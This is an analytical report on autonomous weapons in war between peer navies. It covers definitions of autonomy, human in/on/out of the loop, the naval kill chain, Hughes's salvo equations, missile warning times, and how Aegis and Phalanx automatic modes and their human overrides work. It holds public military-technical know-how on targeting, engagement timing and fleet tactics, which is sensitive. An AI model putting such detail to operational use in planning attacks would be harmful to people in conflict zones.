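# Autonomous weapons in combat between peer navies: why navies automate targeting and what happens to human oversight

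## What is an autonomous weapon, and what would a battle between peer navies involve?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Warships have carried such weapons since the 1980s, mostly guns and missiles for shooting down incoming missiles, and navies are now extending autonomy to missiles that search for ships and to uncrewed vessels. Much of the military case for this concerns war against a peer navy, one that has comparable sensors, missiles and jamming and can sink the other side's main warships. In such a war, a crew may have very little time to stop a missile, the enemy may be hundreds of kilometres away, and the radio link to a weapon may fail. Critics worry that the people responsible for a weapon may no longer be able to see or stop what it does.

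### Who chose the target

Governments have not agreed on an international definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes, so most discussions start from the American one. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". ("Engage" means attack.) A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

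Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons may both steer themselves, search with their own radar and home in alone. Robert Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, explains that a person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own target after a person activates it. Work was US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017 and argues in favour of these weapons, but his distinction follows the directive closely.

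Whether a weapon is autonomous depends largely on what counts as a "specific target group". The Department of Defense says the term covers a particular flotilla of enemy vessels but not a general class or type of target. If an officer fires a missile at three frigates that a patrol aircraft is watching, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if the missile's software selects which of the three to hit. If the officer sends the same missile to a stretch of sea to attack any frigate of that type it finds there, the weapon is autonomous.

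Homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, when the seeker in the nose switches on, are harder to classify. The department still counts them as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics and procedures that maximise the probability that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view at that moment. But ships move while a missile is in the air, and a merchant ship may enter the seeker's view. For a long shot at sea, the classification therefore depends on an estimate of probability, and the definition does not specify how high that probability must be.

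The American definition of an autonomous weapon does not depend on whether the machine has a crew. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, calls the definition functional rather than physical. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* likewise excludes remotely flown drones, "fire-and-forget" bombs, and munitions that circle overhead before striking a target that a person has designated. The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun on crewed warships, is therefore an autonomous weapon when it fires in automatic mode, while an uncrewed boat whose distant operator picks every target is not.

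The definition is broad, and people often use the same words to mean different things. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, the US Navy's Aegis combat system, the Army's Patriot air defence system and Harpy-type loitering munitions as weapons with autonomous functions that states have fielded for decades. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) finds that the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch use variants of the same broad definition. Yet the Congressional Research Service writes that lethal autonomous weapons "are not yet in widespread development". The disagreement is mostly about how to classify weapons that a person supervises, which the Service treats as a separate category and the Pentagon counts as a subset of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive also excludes mines, including those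 that pick their own targets.

These boundaries may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but public reporting up to early December shows no sign of the new text. Bondar and Mande want the revision to cover both the weapons and the software that assigns targets to them.

### In, on and out of the loop

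A second set of terms describes the human's role while the weapon operates. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no one takes part in the attack after activating the weapon.

The Congressional Research Service matches these terms to the directive's categories. Semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, supervised autonomous weapons have a human on the loop, and other autonomous weapons have a human out of the loop. This is convenient but a little loose, because a fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous when a person chose its target, even though it needs no human input after launch. Work uses "in the loop" more strictly, for a system that performs one step and then pauses until its user acts. The stricter sense is more useful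 at sea, because a missile may fly for many minutes after the last human decision.

Work also explains why militaries do not insist on human approval at every step. His example is an American bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles. Each munition finds and attacks a vehicle within seconds, and keeping a human in the loop would take 40 operators, one for each munition. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that US policy does not require a human in the loop. The policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is a looser test.

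American doctrine now anticipates a shift from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. According to a Bloomberg report of June 2026, carried as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a targeting manual that the US military revised in April describes current practice as "human in the loop" but envisions future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the military has not yet put the change that the manual envisions into practice.

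### The kill chain at sea

The kill chain is the series of steps from detecting a target to attacking it and checking the result. *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain* (2023) explains that it is called a chain because an interruption at any stage can break the whole process. According to a naval weapons course text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, every weapon system performs much the same functions, whatever it shoots at. On a modern warship, these functions run roughly as follows.

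1. Detect. Radar, sonar or a receiver that listens for enemy radars picks up a contact. Machines do this already: the U.S. Navy describes the main Aegis radar as an automatic "detect and track" system.
2. Track. Software joins successive detections into a course and speed. The same radar can follow more than 100 targets while it searches for others and guides missiles.
3. Identify. Is the contact a warship, an airliner or a fishing boat? Software can compare its signature with a library of known targets, and operators weigh the result against everything else they know.
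4. Decide. Someone judges whether to attack and with what. People normally hold this step, but Aegis and Patriot have automatic modes in which the machine takes it and an operator can override.
5. Fire. The launch itself is mechanical. The ship that fires need not see the target: the National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) describes an air defence network in which ships launch at targets beyond their own view, using shared tracks and software that pairs weapons with targets.
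6. Guide. The missile or torpedo corrects its path and homes in. Machines have done this since the Second World War.
7. Assess. Sensors check whether the attack worked. In the course text's example, the radar follows an aircraft as it falls into the sea and its transmissions stop. When the target is a ship hundreds of kilometres away, there may be no sensor in place to look.

Machines can already perform each of these steps in at least some system, and the argument about autonomy is largely about steps 3 and 4. Speed matters in those steps because the information can quickly lose its value. The National Academies give the example of defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, where this happens almost at once, and add that a shorter cycle gives a force more chances to engage. The cycle includes the time the fleet takes to share information and agree on what to do, and a faster missile does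 not shorten that time.

People also make choices long before step 1. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes NATO's six-phase targeting process, in which political leaders approve broad sets of targets and staffs turn these into a prioritised list before anyone matches a weapon to a target. By Ekelhof's account, intelligence personnel do about 85 to 90 percent of the work. On this view, human control is spread over the whole process rather than concentrated in the final button press. That is a fair correction to the popular picture, but it applies better to fixed targets, such as road bridges, than to moving ones, such as destroyers. Staff can put an enemy ship on a list weeks ahead, but they cannot say where it will be, so a person or machine still has to find and recognise it shortly before the attack.

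### Automated weapons since 1943

According to Work, the US military began using autonomous functions in May 1943, when it first used the Mk-24 "Fido" torpedo in combat. Aircraft dropped the torpedo near German submarines, and underwater microphones around its body let it locate and follow the sound of its target. Japanese suicide attacks off Okinawa in 1945, and later the threat of atomic bombers, pushed the US military to automate air defence. In 1956, the Navy began developing a computer system to control the air defence of a whole task force. The Aegis and Patriot systems followed in the 1980s, with automatic modes for raids too large for human operators to handle.

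Work divides weapons that select their own targets into three types. Static search weapons wait in one place, like CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979 that listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo at them. Bounded search weapons look for targets within a set area for a limited time, as an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile did in the 1980s. Human-supervised weapons, such as Aegis and Patriot in their automatic modes, attack on their own, but an operator can intervene. The first two names are Work's own, not the Pentagon's.

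Work concludes that eight decades of use have shown autonomous functions to be effective, reliable and safe. The history supports this much better for machines finishing an attack that a person has aimed than for machines finding a target in the open sea. Fido was semi-autonomous, since an aircrew dropped it to attack a particular submarine. Among the weapons that select their own targets, the Tomahawk variant never saw combat, and the Cold War ended without CAPTOR being used in battle. Work also describes an air-launched weapon for hunting mobile missile launchers that passed its tests but never entered service, because Pentagon leaders thought the risk of an unintended engagement (an attack on something the operator did not mean to attack) was too high. The remaining experience is mainly with supervised air defence.

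### What a peer opponent changes

A battle between peer navies might involve two fleets, each with a dozen or so warships, several hundred kilometres apart. The curve of the Earth hides ships from each other's radar beyond a few tens of kilometres, so aircraft, satellites, submarines and uncrewed craft have to do the scouting. Scouting means finding, identifying and tracking the enemy well enough to fire. The main weapon is the anti-ship missile, and each side tries to send a salvo, a group of missiles timed to arrive together. A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes 20 minutes to cover 300 kilometres. In that time, a ship making 30 knots can move about 18 kilometres in any direction.

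A ship that switches on its radar or radio helps the enemy locate it, so a fleet that wants to stay hidden transmits as little as possible, and the enemy tries to jam whatever it does transmit. Bondar and Mande describe the link to a human operator as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, because jamming, terrain, distance or the Earth's curve can cut it and leave most of the craft useless. Missiles are also scarce. A US Arleigh Burke-class destroyer has 90 or 96 launch cells, which it must divide between attack and defence, and it normally goes into port to refill them.

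Against an opponent that cannot threaten the fleet, most of these pressures ease. Ships can leave their radars on, because the enemy can do little even if it knows where they are. Satellite links work, so an officer can ask headquarters for permission. If a contact is doubtful, the captain can send a helicopter to look at it or wait until morning. Keeping a human in the loop adds little risk in this situation. Against a peer, each of those habits becomes dangerous, because the enemy may fire first while the crew is checking, and the radio call asking for approval may give the ship away. This is the core of the military argument for autonomy at sea, which concerns conditions that no navy has yet faced all at once.

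### The limits of the combat record

The closest example is the Falklands War of 1982. Argentine aircraft with French Exocet missiles sank a British destroyer, HMS *Sheffield*, and a large supply ship, so the British fleet was in real danger. But Argentina had only five of the air-launched missiles. Its main warships stayed close to home after a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano*, and the two surface fleets never exchanged salvos.

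In the Black Sea, Ukraine sank the Russian cruiser *Moskva* with shore-launched missiles in 2022 and later destroyed other ships with explosive uncrewed boats. The war is good evidence on jamming. In War on the Rocks, Horowitz cites the disruption of remotely piloted systems there as one reason weapons with AI have become necessary. But Ukraine had almost no fleet for Russia's ships to find.

From late 2023, American and allied destroyers in the Red Sea shot down missiles and drones that the Houthi movement fired from Yemen. These attacks are valuable evidence about defence because they were real and gave crews little time to react. But unlike a peer navy, the Houthis could not hunt the destroyers across an ocean or sink them in numbers, and the ships could leave to reload.

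In the 2026 fighting with Iran, the United States faced a stronger opponent, but again not a fleet on the scale of its own. CSIS reports that the United States lost an F-15E fighter over Iran on the night of April 2 and then used 155 aircraft to bring back the two crew members. A military that can spare so many aircraft for one rescue is not under the pressure a peer would apply, and the loss of an aircraft over land is weak evidence of how missiles would perform against ships.

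Each of these wars provides evidence about one part of the problem: missile attack in the Falklands, jammed links in Ukraine, and interception in the Red Sea. To study how these parts interact when both fleets are hiding, jamming and able to sink each other, navies have to rely on mathematical models, wargames and exercises. The results depend heavily on what the designers assume about how well the sensors and missiles will work.

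## Why does missile combat at sea favour the fleet that strikes first?

Gun battles between warships wore both sides down gradually, and a losing ship could keep firing until near the end. A missile salvo does its damage all at once, and if it lands before the other fleet has launched, the ships it disables never fire. A pair of short equations has become the standard way to quantify this advantage. Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, set them out in full in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (1992).

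Hughes based the equations on the aircraft carrier battles of 1942, probably the closest historical parallel to a missile exchange between peer fleets. A carrier's aircraft, like a salvo of missiles, struck all at once, and Hughes found that one carrier's aircraft could typically put one enemy carrier out of action. Suppose three carriers meet two. If the three strike first, they disable both opponents and lose nothing. If the two strike first, they leave only one of the three. If both sides launch together, the larger side wins but loses two carriers. In a gun battle with the same numbers, it would have lost the equivalent of about three-quarters of a ship, because its heavier fire would have weakened the enemy before it could do much harm.

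### The salvo equations

For two fleets, A and B, that each fire one salvo at the other, the losses are:

ΔB = (αA − b₃B) ÷ b₁

ΔA = (βB − a₃A) ÷ a₁

- A and B are the numbers of ships in the two fleets.
- ΔA and ΔB are the numbers of ships that each fleet loses.
- α and β are the numbers of well-aimed missiles that each ship of A and each ship of B fires.
- a₃ and b₃ are the numbers of incoming missiles that each ship of A and each ship of B can stop.
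- a₁ and b₁ are the numbers of hits needed to put one ship of A or one ship of B out of action, which is the ship's staying power.

A fleet's losses equal the number of missiles fired at it minus the number its defences can stop, all divided by the number of hits needed to put one ship out of action for the rest of the battle. If the result is negative, the defences stop every missile and the fleet loses no ships. Losses also cannot exceed the number of ships in the fleet. Hughes estimates that sinking a ship takes two to four times as much ordnance as putting it out of action.

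In *Distributed Maritime Operations*, Anthony Cowden, a retired US Navy captain, works through an example with two identical fleets of six ships. Each ship displaces 8,000 tons and carries eight anti-ship missiles. It can stop six incoming missiles: two with defensive missiles, two with a close-range weapon, one by jamming and one with a decoy. Disabling a ship takes 2.64 hits. These figures are rough assumptions rather than measurements of any real ship, and Cowden invites readers to try their own.

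If both fleets launch before either is hit, each sends 48 missiles. Each side's defences stop 36 and the other 12 hit. Dividing 12 by 2.64 gives a loss of 4.55 ships on each side. This figure is best read as lost fighting power, because if the 12 hits fell evenly, every ship would take two and stay in action, badly damaged.

If B's missiles instead land before A has launched, A again loses 4.55 ships, which leaves it the equivalent of 1.45 ships with about 12 missiles between them. B can stop 36, so A's reply does no damage. The ships and weapons are the same as before, so the change in order alone reduces B's loss from 4.55 ships to none.

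Hughes condensed this into advice that naval officers still quote, "fire effectively first". Firing first achieves nothing if the attack is too small. If three of A's ships fire first at all six of B's, B stops all 24 missiles. B then fires 48 at A's three ships, which can stop only 18.

Firing first can outweigh having more ships. Michael Armstrong (2013), in *The Salvo Combat Model with a Sequential Exchange of Fire*, considers four ships against five, where each ship fires four missiles, stops two incoming missiles and is disabled by three hits. If both sides fire together, the smaller fleet loses all four of its ships. If it fires first, it disables two of the five and loses only 1.33 of its own. Armstrong calculates that, with ships like these, one that fires first is worth 1.74 that fire second. But if the larger fleet has eight ships, the order no longer matters, because the larger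 fleet can stop every missile the smaller one fires and destroy it whether it fires first or second.

Armstrong also applied the method to the Battle of the Coral Sea in May 1942, where two American and two Japanese carriers struck each other at about the same time. His model estimates that the Americans would lose an average of 1.82 carriers in such an exchange, but only 0.17 if they struck first. Adding a third American carrier without striking first would reduce the average loss only to 1.57. A single American carrier would have gained almost nothing by striking first because it had too few aircraft to cripple two opponents. These are calculated outcomes that differ from the actual battle, though the inputs come from its historical record.

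### Why small differences decide the battle

In Cowden's example, a fleet's losses depend heavily on how many missiles each ship manages to stop.

| Missiles each ship stops | Ships lost, by the formula | Ships lost, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.4 | 6 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

If each ship intercepts one more missile, the fleet's losses halve, as Cowden points out in recommending extra decoys, but if each intercepts one fewer, the whole fleet is lost. Losses are this sensitive because the defences stop most of the salvo and the damage comes from the small remainder. When 48 missiles arrive and the fleet stops 36, 12 get through, so a modest drop in interceptions causes a proportionally larger rise in the number that get through.

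How sharply the outcome changes depends on staying power, the number of hits a ship can take. Between equal fleets, the share of ships lost is the number of missiles that get through per ship, divided by staying power. A fleet therefore goes from losing no ships to losing all of them as the number getting through rises from zero to 2.64 per ship. Each ship fires eight missiles, so misjudging either side's performance by one or two missiles can turn one result into the other. Big-gun fleets had far more margin. Bradley Fiske, an American officer who tabulated gun battles in 1905, assumed that a salvo removed about a tenth of the enemy's strength. At that rate, an admiral who started badly could see it happening and turn away.

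Hughes calls a battle stable if the side with the greater fighting potential reliably wins. His main finding is that missile battles become less stable as striking power outgrows staying power. In the published version, *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (Hughes, 1995), he identifies weak staying power as the likely root cause. Once a single ship can disable several like itself, the weaker fleet can win by striking first, and the stronger fleet has much more to lose from a mistake. Both sides therefore have a reason to shoot early in a crisis.

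His remedies are to build tougher ships or more of them, and neither has much to do with speed. Of all the attributes he tested, the number of ships gave the most consistent advantage. If one fleet has twice as many ships, each ship on the other side needs twice the striking power, defences and staying power to match it. Even one extra ship makes a large difference. If seven of Cowden's ships exchange salvos with six, all six go out of action and the larger fleet loses only 2.3.

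### Scouting and alertness

The basic equations assume that every missile is well aimed and every defender is ready. Hughes relaxed this by adding multipliers between zero and one. With the two that matter most here, the loss to fleet B becomes:

ΔB = (σαA − δb₃B) ÷ b₁

Here σ (sigma) is A's scouting effectiveness, the share of its striking power that remains after imperfect detection and tracking. δ (delta) is B's alertness, the share of its defences that work when the missiles arrive. Hughes also includes terms for training and decoys.

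A modest drop in either multiplier can change the result. Cowden's fleet loses all six ships if its alertness is below about 89 percent. At half alertness, each ship stops three missiles rather than six. If A's scouting effectiveness falls to 75 percent, only 36 of its 48 missiles are well aimed, and B stops them all.

Improving one of the two multipliers can also weaken the other. A ship that keeps its radar off to stay hidden may notice an attack late. Hughes lists overly strict radio and radar silence among the causes of surprise, which he considers likely to be fatal in a missile battle.

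The few recent attacks on warships fit the emphasis on alertness. In 2006 a missile fired from Lebanon hit the Israeli corvette *Hanit*, which carried both defensive missiles and jammers. According to Yao Ming Tiah's *An Analysis of Small Navy Tactics Using a Modified Hughes’ Salvo Model* (2007), the crew had not activated them because of trouble telling hostile contacts from nearby Israeli aircraft. Steven Wills (2022), a naval historian at the Center for Maritime Strategy, groups *Hanit* with the American frigate *Stark*, which an Iraqi missile damaged badly in 1987, and perhaps with *Moskva*, as ships that were not ready. The American destroyers *Mason* and *Nitze*, which were ready, defeated a Houthi missile attack in 2016. All of these attacks involved only one or two ships, so they cannot show how a fleet would fare against dozens of missiles at once.

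### Spreading out and firing together

The US Navy's current operating concept, distributed maritime operations, spreads ships out while concentrating their fire on the same targets. Hughes's work gives some support to both spreading out and concentrating fire. When one ship can disable several, a tight formation risks losing everything to a single salvo, though ships that stay together can pool their defences.

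Cowden uses the equations to test the concept and is sceptical. Suppose A divides into two groups of three, and B finds and attacks one group with all six of its ships. B's salvo is enough to disable 11.4 ships, so it disables all three. The group's own 24 missiles do no damage, and neither do the other group's 24 if they arrive later, because B can stop each batch separately. In the even exchange, A fired the same 48 missiles together and disabled 4.55 ships.

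A's attack does no damage unless enough of its ships fire together. B can stop 36 missiles, so it stops all 32 fired by four ships, but five ships firing together disable 1.5 of B's ships and six disable 4.55. If jamming keeps the order to fire from reaching two of the six ships, the attack fails completely. Cowden concludes that a distributed fleet that cannot coordinate its fire loses in every scenario. He advises a commander whose communications cannot support a joint attack to regroup within the limits of those communications or, if there is no time, to withdraw.

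He finds that splitting the fleet helps in one case. If B sees only one of A's two groups but both fire together, A loses three ships instead of 4.55 and still does full damage. He credits this to scouting and concealment rather than to distribution.

Tiah's results are more favourable to dispersal, but they depend on a similar surprise. His thesis, which Hughes supervised, sets four modern frigates against twelve simpler corvettes and assumes that some missiles get through even good defences. Only the frigates have patrol aircraft to find the enemy. Tiah scores each battle by dividing the share of the enemy fleet disabled by the share of the home fleet lost, so a score above one is a win. When each fleet stays together and the two exchange salvos, the frigates score 0.54. When two frigates act as bait with their radars on and two approach silently, they score 1.08 with the same weapons,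 because the corvettes can hit only the two they know about. If the corvettes achieve the surprise instead, the frigates' score falls to 0.27.

Tiah lists an effective communications system as a precondition for this, so he and Cowden disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Armstrong and Powell's *A Stochastic Salvo Model Analysis of the Battle of the Coral Sea* likewise finds that the Americans could have gained by dispersing their carriers. In each analysis, spreading out helps a fleet that can hide part of its force and still attack with enough weapons.

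### How much the equations can tell

Hughes did not think his model could forecast a battle. He wrote that any combat simulation, however detailed, has "little or no predictive power", because nobody knows the right inputs in advance. Thomas Beall, a thesis student at Hughes's school, checked the equations against 14 battles from the two world wars. They reproduced the results fairly well, but only when Beall entered which ships had actually fought, when they had opened fire and how often they had hit. Hughes wanted the model for comparing ship designs and thinking about tactics, and it is reasonable to limit conclusions from it to those uses.

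The basic equations also leave out chance. Armstrong (2005), in *A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat*, replaces the fixed numbers with probabilities. In one of his examples, two equal fleets always destroy each other under the basic equations, but do so only 29 percent of the time when chance is included. Each side has a 25 percent chance of being the only one with survivors, and both have survivors in the remaining 21 percent of cases.

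Chance makes the thresholds less sharp but does not remove them. In another example, the basic equations predict that seven ships will certainly beat six, while Armstrong puts the probability at 67 percent. With six against six it is 19 percent, so one extra ship still more than triples the chance of winning. He also finds that a stronger fleet should prefer predictable conditions, while a weaker one should seek uncertainty, for instance by using experimental technology. This implies that a weaker navy has more reason to risk using unproven autonomous weapons than a stronger one does.

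When Armstrong later tested the probabilistic version against 486 simulated scenarios, it performed well except where missiles tended to succeed or fail together. This exception could matter for autonomous weapons, because if every missile in a salvo runs the same recognition software, a decoy that fools one may also fool the others.

Wills accepts the equations but argues that the usual values for defence are out of date, since they are based on a 1994 thesis about missile attacks between 1967 and 1991. Both missiles and defences have improved since then. To get better values, he proposes firing real salvos at a retired Aegis cruiser with its defences running automatically. Higher values could remove the advantage of firing first. For example, if Cowden's ships could each stop eight missiles instead of six, neither fleet could hurt the other with one salvo.

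### Would faster decisions win the first strike?

The equations give less support than it might seem to the common argument that navies should give machines more of the decision because the advantage of striking first makes faster decisions valuable.

To get the full benefit of a first strike, a fleet must land its missiles before the enemy launches. Its lead therefore has to be longer than the missiles' flight time, say 20 minutes for a shot of 300 kilometres. Suppose two fleets find each other at the same moment. One has good software and launches after two minutes, while the other takes ten. The slower fleet still launches 12 minutes before it is hit, so each side loses 4.55 ships, as in the even exchange, and the faster fleet gains nothing by launching eight minutes earlier. A fleet that finds the enemy an hour before the enemy finds it can take ten minutes to decide and still strike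 first.

Decision time does become the bottleneck when, for example, a staff needs half an hour to sort out its contacts or an officer is waiting for permission over a jammed link. Faster missiles also make short delays matter more. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers 300 kilometres in about three minutes, so a lead of eight minutes would decide the battle. But a navy has to show that it is in one of these situations, and in many of them it could shorten the delay by giving the officer on the spot authority to fire, without handing the choice to a machine.

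Finding the right target may be harder than deciding quickly. In *Air-launched missile attacks on ships*, a 1979 study for the RAND Corporation, Frederic Nyland concluded that uncertainty about which ship was which limited missile attacks more than the defences did. Sensors are much better now, but so are decoys. Software that sorts warships from merchant ships could considerably raise a fleet's scouting effectiveness while a person still approves each attack.

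Software could also help ships coordinate a salvo by sharing out targets and timing the missiles' arrival. Armstrong (2006), in *Effective Attacks In The Salvo Combat Model*, shows how easily an attacker can waste a salvo by spreading it badly. If each ship can stop three missiles and takes three hits to disable, six missiles aimed at one ship will disable it, but the same six split evenly between two ships achieve nothing. Jeffrey Cares, another of the school's students, ran 275 simulated battles in which ships often picked the same targets as each other.

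This is different from letting each vessel act alone. An uncrewed ship that loses its link and attacks on its own sends eight missiles at a fleet that can stop 36. In the equations, its attack does no damage unless the others attack at the same moment, perhaps on a plan agreed before the link failed.

Hughes also defines a ship's striking and defensive power as what it could do under ideal command and control, so poor command can only reduce it. On this definition, software that speeds up or improves decisions brings a fleet closer to what its weapons can already do, but it cannot replace missing ships or make a hull survive more hits.

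The case for speed is strongest in the alertness term. An attacking fleet may have minutes or hours to choose when to fire, but a ship under attack has only seconds to detect, identify and engage each missile. In Cowden's example, the defending fleet is lost if each ship misses just one more missile.

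## How much time does a ship have to stop an incoming missile?

The number of missiles a ship can stop depends heavily on how early its radar detects them, and missile designers try to delay detection as long as possible. A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, so the curve of the Earth hides it from the ship's radar until it comes within a distance called the radar horizon. On a 300-kilometre flight, the radar can detect the missile only for about the last 26 kilometres.

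### The radar horizon

Engineers estimate this distance with a short formula, which takes both heights in metres and gives an answer in kilometres:

distance ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

The factor 4.12 accounts for normal air bending radar waves slightly downwards, which lets a radar detect objects a little past the geometric horizon. For an antenna 16 metres up and a missile at 5 metres, the square roots are 4 and about 2.24, so the distance is about 26 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, just below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 86 seconds. At 1,000 metres per second, about three times the speed of sound, it takes 26 seconds.

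A taller mast helps only a little, because the detection distance grows with the square root of the antenna's height. Raising the antenna from 16 to 25 metres adds about four kilometres, or about four seconds of warning against the faster missile.

These figures are illustrative, and the actual warning time may be shorter. Turbulent air and coastal clutter can make a radar miss real contacts or show false ones, according to Christi Montgomery's *Trust in the Machine* (2019), a paper for the US Naval War College.

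In War on the Rocks' *Red Sky in Morning*, US Navy engineering officer Ryan Hilger writes that the Exocets that hit *Stark* took almost two minutes to fly 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres). He estimates that a Kalibr, a Russian missile that accelerates to Mach 3 before impact, would cover the same distance in 45 seconds. Dense air makes it hard to sustain Mach 3 just above the waves, so 26 seconds is a demanding case rather than a typical one.

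### What a ten-second pause costs

Suppose the ship detects the missile as it crosses the horizon, and the ship's interceptor averages 900 metres per second. If the crew fires after 10 seconds, the faster missile is 15.7 kilometres away. The missile and interceptor close at 1,900 metres per second and meet 7.4 kilometres from the ship. If the crew fires after 20 seconds, the two meet 2.7 kilometres from the ship. The missile is then less than three seconds from impact, so there is no time for a second shot.

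| Missile speed | Warning time | Interception if the ship fires after 10 seconds | Interception if it fires after 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 86 seconds | 17.0 km away | 14.8 km away |
| 1,000 m/s | 26 seconds | 7.4 km away | 2.7 km away |

The extra ten seconds matter much less against the slower missile. If the ship needs three seconds to see whether an interceptor has hit and to fire another, it gets at least five attempts at the slower missile whether it starts after 10 seconds or 20. It gets two attempts at the faster one if it starts after 10 seconds, but only one if it starts after 20.

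The calculation leaves out the time interceptors take to climb out of their launchers and turn, changes in their speed, and their inability to hit anything very close to the ship. It also leaves out the option of firing two at once instead of waiting to see whether the first one hits, which saves time but empties the launchers faster.

Moving the human from in the loop to on the loop saves this time only if the weapon fires immediately. If the software waits five seconds for a supervisor to object, the ship intercepts the faster missile about 2.4 kilometres closer in, just as it would if the crew had spent five seconds approving the shot. The two arrangements still differ when the person is busy or confused and does nothing, because the ship then fires only if the human is on the loop.

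### How Aegis follows rules written in advance

Aegis lets the crew make some decisions beforehand because warning of a missile can be short. According to *Fire Control Systems*, a US Navy training text, operators control the system with "doctrine statements", which define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions.

Montgomery describes these statements as if-then rules. The conditions can include a contact's range, bearing, altitude, course and speed, how close it will pass, and whether it answers an electronic identification signal as a friendly aircraft would. A simplified rule might be to engage any contact that is flying low and fast towards the ship from a certain direction and gives no friendly reply. Crews write the rules before a deployment, using what they know about the threats in the region, and should update them when the ship moves to another area.

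The crew also chooses how much the system may do on its own. In manual operation, people select the target, choose the weapon and fire. With more automation, the software ranks the threats and picks a weapon but waits for approval. In automatic operation, it can also launch the weapon at any contact that meets the rules, while the crew watches and can stop it. Because a rule can cover a single sector or type of threat, a ship could in principle respond automatically to sea-skimming missiles from one direction and leave everything else to its operators.

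The crew can also physically prevent a launch. Montgomery describes a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch that disables the missile launchers whatever the software recommends. A naval training slide, FAS's *Weapon Posture 1*, describes a posture in which the system may track and engage automatically at the command's discretion, but operators must still take further steps before any weapon can fire. Work adds that Aegis can return quickly to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby.

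According to Montgomery, the US Navy deliberately kept a human decision before launch, even though the system could work without one. The Aegis operators she interviewed gave two reasons: they thought the decision to use lethal force belonged to the commanding officer, and they did not trust the system enough, partly because they did not fully understand how the rules interacted. The second reason is serious because a crew that cannot predict what its own rules will do has not really made the decision in advance.

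Montgomery considers this practice increasingly dangerous. Her paper opens with a fictional attack on a destroyer in the South China Sea. The crew has set Aegis to wait for permission, so it does not stop the supersonic missiles that hit the ship less than five seconds after the call to battle stations. The story illustrates the timing problem but does not show how likely such an attack is. The destroyer is also on a peacetime patrol, and a captain who expected an attack could choose other settings.

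Rich Calabrese, a director at Aegis's maker, Lockheed Martin, goes further in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis*. He says that Aegis could in theory always have operated fully autonomously, and that "there's really no time for the operator to be in the loop". He expects operators to monitor the system and intervene by "negation", stopping an action rather than approving it. Lockheed has a commercial interest in selling automation, and his statement is too general because an operator does have time to approve a shot against the slower missile in the table.

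### Phalanx and other close-in defences

If a missile gets past the interceptors, decision time shrinks to a few seconds. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, another Navy training text, describes Phalanx as a ship's final defence against missiles that get through the outer layers, and lists an automatic and a manual mode. Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun with its own radar and computer, so it can keep working when the ship's main systems are damaged.

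In automatic mode, Phalanx carries out the last stages of the kill chain by itself. A search antenna measures the position and movement of each contact. The computer discards anything moving away from the ship, anything that could not turn in time to hit it, and anything outside a speed range that the operator can adjust. When a remaining contact is about 8 kilometres away, the computer passes it to a second, more precise antenna. The gun opens fire when the target is about 2 kilometres away, shooting 75 rounds a second. The radar tracks both the missile and the bullets so the computer can correct the aim. The weapon then checks whether the target is still a threat.

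A missile travelling at 1,000 metres per second crosses those last 2 kilometres in two seconds, and one travelling at 300 metres per second takes less than seven. An operator can set Phalanx to recommend firing and wait for approval, but against a fast missile the approval would probably come too late. The useful human decision is therefore whether to switch on automatic mode. That decision needs care because Phalanx cannot read the signals that identify friendly aircraft and has been involved in several friendly-fire accidents.

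Even a successful shot at this range can damage the ship. During an exercise in 1983, the Phalanx gun on the American frigate *Antrim* destroyed a target drone, but the wreckage bounced off the sea and struck the ship, starting a fire and killing a civilian instructor. The gun has little time to destroy a fast missile at a safer distance, so navies treat it as a last resort and try to intercept missiles farther out.

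Other close-in defences use the same approach. SeaRAM combines Phalanx's sensors with short-range missiles. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* describes the Ship Self-Defense System, which merges detections from several sensors and either recommends a response or, in automatic mode, carries it out. The response may be a weapon, jamming, a decoy or a cloud of radar-reflecting chaff. Automating the decoys is much easier to justify than automating the missiles, because a missile launched by mistake can destroy an airliner, whereas a mistaken decoy launch wastes little.

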